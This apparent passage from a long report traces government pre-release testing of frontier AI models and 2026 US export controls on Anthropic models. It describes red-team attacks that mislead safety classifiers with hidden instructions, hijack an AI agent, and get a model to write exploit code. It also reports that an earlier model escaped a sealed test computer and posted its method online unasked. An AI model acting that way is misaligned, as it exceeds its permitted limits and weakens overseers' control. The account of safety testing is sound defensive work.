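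The memorandum required agencies to share their test results with the US AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The Energy Department also had to send the president a summary at least once a year and recommend whether corrective action was needed, including action to prevent the disclosure of restricted data.

Anthropic says the NNSA gives it only "high-level metrics and guidance". The company might learn that a model did worryingly well in some area, but not which questions it answered or what made the answers dangerous. This makes the problem hard to fix precisely, because Anthropic can't reproduce it or check for itself that a fix has worked. It can still build a classifier that looks for general signs of a conversation about weapons, because that doesn't require knowing the secrets the classifier protects.

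Neither the memorandum nor the May 2026 announcement lets the testers block a release. NIST said the agreements would support "voluntary product improvements", so a developer still decides how to respond to a bad result.

### What outsiders and allies can't check

An outsider can find out that the NNSA tests Anthropic's models, but not how hard the tests were, how the models did or whether a later version fixed a problem. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations but did not list the models or results. Scores for Anthropic's classifier are public, but they come from artificial prompts that the company wrote and the NNSA checked. Nobody else can repeat the test without the list of signs.

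It can even be hard to tell whether a particular model had a nuclear test. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The table of contents in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that July, lists chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear section. Anthropic had reorganised the risks it reports on, so the missing section doesn't mean that the NNSA had stopped testing, though someone comparing the two cards can't rule that out.

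Allied governments are mostly in the same position. The Bletchley plan to share test results covered only what a government could share safely, and results based on nuclear weapons data are among the hardest to share that way. Britain may be a partial exception because it has exchanged nuclear weapons information with the United States under a 1958 defence agreement, but it isn't public whether the two have shared any AI test results this way. Germany or Japan would have to rely on the US government's account of the results.

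Britain also has a civilian tester, AISI, and a secret counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Little is public about how they work together on unreleased models, including whether the centre runs models on classified systems or sees AISI's full results. The US memorandum at least set out which agency should test what and who should receive the findings.

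More of the British results are public, however. AISI published the number of attempts and successes in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 has sections on AISI's tests of hacking and alignment. AISI doesn't seem to have had a weaker version of the models, either. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. An ally can therefore learn something about a model's hacking ability from AISI's published scores, although AISI may leave out anything it learned using secret information.

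## 2025: the British and American institutes turn to security and gain deeper access

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

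Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and for frontier models he seems to have been right. The institute had already been testing them for hacking, chemistry and biology when it still had "safety" in its name, and it continued to study how AI might escape human control. The main additions were a team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, which AI Now considers dangerous because the models are vulnerable to cyber attack. The government described the partnership only as a way to assess risks.

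In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle assured developers that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He told the institute to test models from any country and said Britain would share the results with its allies but couldn't discuss them publicly. A written statement to Parliament ten days later repeated the promise to share results with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Neither the remarks nor the statement named the allies or specified how much they would see. AISI has since published a good deal, including its Mythos scores, so less has been kept secret than Kyle suggested.

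On the day of the speech, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models it tested, on using AI in public services and scientific research.

### Washington's version

The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems and compare those systems with American ones.

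Opinions differed on how much this changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop them from limiting innovators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

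The last item on Lutnick's list was the important one for allies. CAISI was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Kyle had promised to share results with allies, but Lutnick didn't mention them. His list referred to foreign governments as adversaries or regulators. Yet when the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration" with its British partner.

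The new instructions did not stop CAISI from working with other countries. But an ally that shared evidence of a flaw in an American model was now giving it to an agency ordered to resist some of the laws that such evidence might support. This was an obvious problem for the EU, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply that August. Britain had no such law, which probably made it an easier partner.

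The American institute's partnership with its British counterpart did continue. Quartz reported that both institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in May, and in September the two governments included them in a wider technology deal. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. The deal's text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding*, gives the institutes three tasks: developing good methods and standards for measuring AI models, improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff. It doesn't mention sharing unreleased models or test results.

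The memorandum was not legally binding and was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade deal. By December the United States had paused it. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) attributes the pause to American frustration with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards, which were largely unrelated to testing AI models. The pause may not have affected the institutes, because they already had an agreement from April 2024 that the memorandum left unchanged. In the summer of 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but this doesn't show whether they were still sharing findings about unreleased American models.

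### What OpenAI and Anthropic shared

On 12 September 2025, six days before the two governments signed the technology deal, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the institutes.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI worked on ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system's parts fit together, but attacked the product only after release. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July.

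CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT agent, using the agent itself to help with the search. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for that session, then posed as the user on other websites they had logged into. The testers first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They later got past those defences by combining the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

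OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them, but customers already had the product, and OpenAI doesn't say how long after the launch CAISI found the problems. Early access did not catch the flaws before release, though what the testers learned from it may have helped them later.

AISI started earlier and saw more. In May it began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, about two months before the release of ChatGPT agent and three before that of GPT-5. OpenAI gave it:

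- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the models with certain safeguards removed
- the company's internal guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the separate AI models that monitor conversations for danger
- tests with particular protections switched off, so that it could probe others on their own

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. The two teams met roughly once a week, and each time OpenAI strengthened a prototype, AISI attacked it again. Some reports led to product changes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how long the repairs took. It says only that it "triaged" the reports, so it may not have fixed every flaw.

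According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find attacks that worked across many requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. Developing these attacks set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The institutes tested these on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic also gave them models with different levels of protection, details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses, specific lists of prohibited requests and the classifiers' scores. Testers could use the scores to see how close an attack had come to succeeding and adjust the next attempt. At critical times the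 teams were in contact every day.

The testers found they could mislead early classifiers with hidden instructions, or disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured its safeguards after one attack because a patch would have left them open to similar attacks. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long repairs took. It also doesn't say which institute found which weakness.

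Most public information about this work comes from the companies, which chose the examples. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both developers provided in-depth access, including tools and safeguard details that weren't public. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the research, done with AISI, produced "concrete security improvements". Neither gives its own count of the flaws or lists any that remained.

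Still, this was much deeper access than Sunak had announced in 2023, and OpenAI seems to have given the British institute more of it than the American one. It also changed the institutes' work from measuring what models could do to helping companies build better defences. OpenAI argues that such continuing work can be more valuable than a single test before launch, and the results partly support this. But an institute that has spent three months improving a company's safeguards and then assesses them is partly judging its own work.

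### Google's late safety report

AISI had no such early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, saying that it beat its rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days Google made it available to all free users, but it published no safety report at the time. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, said that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production.

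Fortune (2025) argued that Google had broken its 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on major new models. Google produced a short model card 22 days after the release, and on 28 April added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. The longer document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

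This was the background to the British lawmakers' open letter of 29 August about Google DeepMind's Seoul promises, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). It now has 63 signatures, from members of both houses at Westminster and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates.

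Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. Its models went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", a spokesperson told Nolan, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release, though the spokesperson's statement could easily give the impression that AISI had checked it beforehand.

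Whether Google broke its commitments depends on their wording. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has an unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| What companies promised in Seoul | What Google did | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| To assess a model's risks before deploying it | Said nine days after release that it had already run safety tests | What counts as deployment |
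| To consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Gave AISI the model after release | Who decides what is appropriate |
| To be open with the public about all this, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Published a short card after 22 days and details after 34 | Any deadline |
| To explain how outsiders such as governments are involved, "if at all" | Confirmed AISI's role five months after release | Any deadline, and whether to do so for each model |

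The letter's complaint is therefore weak if it means that Google had to let AISI test the model first, because no company promised that in Seoul. The complaint about openness is stronger. Google could have said in one sentence whether a government had tested the model, but it left a journalist's question on the subject unanswered. The commitments set no date for reports, but a report that arrives a month after hundreds of millions of people have received a model isn't much use to anyone deciding whether to trust it.

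The text gave Britain no special claim on Google either. It mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", which it defines by the location of the company's headquarters. Google signed as a Californian company, so its home government was the United States, even though Google DeepMind is in London. British testers would come under "other bodies" that the company's government considered appropriate. In 2024 Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only developer to show AISI a model early, and its London location seemed a possible reason. A year later AISI had to wait, even though Google DeepMind was still in London, while OpenAI, in San Francisco, was about to let the institute study its unreleased safeguards.

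Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to issue one for its Deep Research tool and issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". By the time of the letter, xAI had not published one for Grok 4, released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. He wanted regulation instead of company pledges.

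Kyle had proposed something similar during the 2024 election campaign, when he said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. But TIME noted reports from February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. Without a law, the parliamentarians could only embarrass Google, though doing so got them an answer about AISI. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, to whom they had written, called for a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the United States to set it up.

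## April 2026: which governments were shown Claude Mythos Preview first

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company officially announced it. The model had looked so capable in training that Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, a step it had not taken with earlier models. About two weeks before the launch, Anthropic accidentally leaked a draft blog post about the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Foreign officials could therefore have learned about Mythos from the technology press before Anthropic told them.

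Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. It did nearly all of this without human direction.

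Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. That should have worried governments more than the individual flaws, because every other leading developer was working on the same abilities.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public, although its safety policy didn't require this. The organisations in Project Glasswing could use it only for cyber security work. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, so that the organisations could do defensive work that looks much like an attack.

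### From 11 partners to about 200

Anthropic named 11 launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use across the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

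On 2 June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the roughly 50 original partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic had prepared the expansion in "close collaboration" with the partners, the security industry, the US government and others. It didn't list the new members or their countries, so the announcement doesn't show whether they included any foreign government body.

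Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access in early June. This matches the sum of Anthropic's two figures, but the new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model, so the number using it may have been lower for a while. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a broader programme for security professionals.

### Washington is briefed, then asks for more

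Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what Mythos could do in attack and defence. The company told Platformer that the briefings had included CAISI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed that the Trump administration knew about the model in advance (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

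Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer couldn't establish whether officials had accepted. This is odd, because the company had signed a 2024 agreement giving CAISI access to its major models before release. CAISI may have tested Mythos without announcing it, since it often doesn't publish its results. The public evidence from launch day shows that two American agencies had heard about the model, but not that either had run it.

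Relations between Anthropic and the US government were poor at the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. In mid-April the company still couldn't take Pentagon contracts, though it could work with the rest of the government.

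Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that several other agencies had asked whether they could use the model, and that the White House budget office had emailed to say it was looking into the matter. The Energy and Treasury departments had an obvious use for it, since they help protect the power grid and the financial system. As far as is publicly known, JPMorganChase had Mythos before the Treasury did, though unnamed sources expected agencies to get access within weeks.

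Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House the next day for a meeting that officials called "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The story relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*US security agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Curry (2026) wrote in *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* that the agency was scanning its own systems for weaknesses, and that the sources placed it among the 40 or so organisations with access. If so, the NSA may have had the model since the launch or earlier.

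The NSA's access to Mythos is awkward for foreign governments because the agency breaks into other countries' networks to collect intelligence as well as defending American systems, and the model could help with both. None of the reports described the NSA using it against anyone.

### Was Britain the only other government?

*Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, the Miami Herald's syndicated New York Times report of 22 April, says that "Britain was the only other nation to gain access". Other outlets made similar claims, but Anthropic's own documents neither confirm nor contradict them. The launch announcement doesn't mention Britain. It refers to continuing discussions with US officials and offers help to "local, state, and federal representatives", presumably American. The system card says only that the outside testers included "government organizations".

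The plural could mean AISI and an American agency, or it could include another country that did not want to disclose its access. Another European country is less likely, because Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies and only Germany's BSI said it was even in talks with Anthropic, as The Decoder noted. The EU's agency, ENISA, declined to comment. Britain was probably the only foreign government running Mythos in April, but this conclusion rests on journalists' reporting and other governments' silence.

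AISI also seems to have had the model before the announcement. The system card, published on 7 April, describes an unnamed outside body's tests of "an early snapshot". This snapshot was the first to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, but it failed on another simulation built around industrial equipment. AISI published the same two results six days later. The match isn't perfect, because the card says the first task would take an expert over 10 hours, while AISI estimates 20. But the passage also uses the British spelling "defences", which is unusual for a San Francisco company.

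If the tester was AISI, British officials ran Mythos before any American agency is publicly known to have. The NSA might have started just as early, since nobody has published the date its access began.

### What AISI measured

AISI gave the model two kinds of hacking test. In "capture the flag" exercises, it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

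These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. The 32-step simulation, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", tests whether a model can do this, from scouting the network to taking full control of it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the simulation in three of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

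Mythos's higher average comes largely from three perfect runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. The other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. The big change was that Mythos sometimes reached the end, whereas earlier models stopped short. It is hard to say from ten attempts how often it would do so, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

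AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulations had no staff watching for intruders, lacked many common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The model's failure on the industrial simulation was hard to interpret because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, so the test did not show what it could do with the industrial equipment.

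### What the British government did with the results

Two days after AISI published, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber security at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and sign up for the National Cyber Security Centre's free warnings. The centre's head, Richard Horne, made a similar appeal in the Financial Times (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

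The letter also said that AI capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI had already found most of this acceleration before Mythos. It estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By May, AISI thought that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend, but it didn't know whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

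The following week the communications regulator, Ofcom, passed the finding on to operators of essential services. In its letter, Ofcom described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than earlier models, whereas the ministers had written "substantially". Each description matches part of AISI's results. The institute reported "continued improvement" on the capture-the-flag exercises and "significant improvement" on the longer simulations, which are closer to a real attack. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in May that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planned to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges.

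Officials also tried to extend access beyond testing so that British companies could use the model defensively. Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described talks about letting British firms, especially financial ones, use it under supervision.

Most of the resulting advice was old. Kendall and Jarvis said that the right precautions were the ones experts already recommended against ordinary attacks. A government without access to Mythos could have sent much the same letter. But the British government could add a measurement by its own staff, which probably made the warning more convincing to company boards used to hearing AI developers describe their products as dangerous.

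### What the others could find out

Governments without access could still read the system card, which runs to 244 pages, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. On CyberGym, a public test in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67.

The card also discloses some embarrassing incidents. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos to escape from a sealed computer and send a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Officials couldn't have discovered this from a few days with the finished model, because it happened inside the company with an earlier version.

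Governments could learn much less about the flaws themselves. Anthropic published technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, which reveals nothing about the flaw but will later let the company prove what it had found in April. According to Cyber Daily, 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in mid-April. Keeping them secret was sensible because attackers could have exploited the details. But it meant that a foreign ministry running the affected software couldn't find out which of its systems were exposed. It had to wait for the software's maintainers to release repairs, which then reach users in every country.

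Private briefings filled some of the gap. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, met Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, and the European Commission met the company at least three times in the first two weeks without agreeing on how the Commission might get the model. In such meetings, officials can ask about things that no system card covers, such as their own country's software.

Some authorities acted without waiting for access. The European Central Bank began quietly asking banks about their defences. British regulators, who had AISI's results, were doing the same. Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, objected that a company could restrict access using criteria that were "opaque and unappealable".

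On 21 April Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorised users had accessed a version of Mythos. If the report was right, those users had used the model before nearly every government in the world.

How much the excluded governments lost depends partly on how long Mythos stayed ahead. AP (2026) reported that Clark expected other companies to have similar systems "in a few months" and Chinese developers to publish comparable open-weight models a year to a year and a half after that. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected open-weight models to catch up at finding flaws in about six months. His estimate is closer than Clark's to the four-to-seven-month gap that AISI measured in July.

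Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated from the start. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* reports their arguments that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. The first point is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, and Clark had said it was not a "special model". The lack of a catastrophe within a few weeks is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's safeguards may have been working or attackers may have been slow to change their methods.

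## June to August 2026: the White House gains a say over who may use new models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own which organisations could use Mythos Preview. By the end of July, the US government had forced two newer Anthropic models offline and asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved customers. Of the steps below, only the Commerce Department's letters legally bound a developer.

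| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing models before release | Binds federal agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Commerce letter restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binds Anthropic, with civil and criminal penalties |
| 25 June (date reported) | White House offices ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request |
| 26 June | Commerce letter letting approved US organisations use Mythos 5 | Binding, but loosens the order of 12 June |
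| 30 June | Commerce letter lifting the remaining controls | Ends the licence requirement, with conditions |
| July | Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | Officially voluntary |
| 4 August | Companies review a draft framework for vetting models | Voluntary |

### The executive order of 2 June

In May, the White House invited leading AI executives to watch President Trump sign an almost identical draft of the order, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials had spent weeks fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

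The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.

In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it was still building would count as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

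The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA led this work, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. The order's threshold covers only hacking, not the biological and chemical risks that CAISI tested for.

The order says the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although press reports usually described them as a period before public release. The difference matters for a model under restricted release, such as Mythos Preview. Under the order's wording, the government could have had it for up to 30 days before JPMorganChase or Cisco did. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still follow the framework.

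The order does not mention allied governments or specify whether a foreign testing body such as AISI could be a trusted partner. If it could, a developer using the framework might show a model to the US government a month before showing it to the UK government.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios reported that David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured this approach because he thought licensing would lead to "regulatory capture" by the biggest developers. But the clause limits only what that section authorises, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used some of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

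### Commerce forces two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Before the launch, Anthropic's staff and testers from the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

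Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

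Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026).

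Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" was anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. It did not matter whether the person came from an allied country or was already in the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models they may have helped to build. The order also blocked foreign governments. As worded, this included Britain's government, whose testers had just helped to check Fable's safeguards.

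Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Some organisations also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version. Cisco and Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, which was still waiting for access, learned that it would not get it.

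The Next Web said the pattern followed the export rule, because American firms kept the model while a European agency lost access. But the letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it seems not to have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have been acting cautiously, or officials may have asked for more than was in the letter. The company did not explain how it decided who could keep the preview.

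### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the national security law site Just Security. It had never used one to control an AI model.

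*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client briefing from another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

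The regulation is an odd basis for an order that treated Canadians the same as Russians. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave the department some factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a worldwide licence requirement on that basis "without precedent".

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

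For foreigners inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard essay argues that answering someone's prompts does not release the technology behind the answers.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export rules already allow a similar risk with ordinary software. Releasing source code, which programmers write, can count as a deemed export, but releasing the compiled version that computers run does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that risk doesn't make releasing compiled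 software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access. They wanted answers by 26 June.

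Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted its controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the department could use the same legal theory again without a judge having ruled on it.

### What Anthropic conceded

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of intense talks. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).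 The US government was now deciding by name who could use a commercial AI model. Its list apparently included no foreign governments.

Semafor had also reported American concerns that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Officials were therefore worried about the foreign organisations Anthropic had chosen on its own, as well as about a jailbreak.

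The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In his third letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

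Anthropic gave more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised the US government:

- "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
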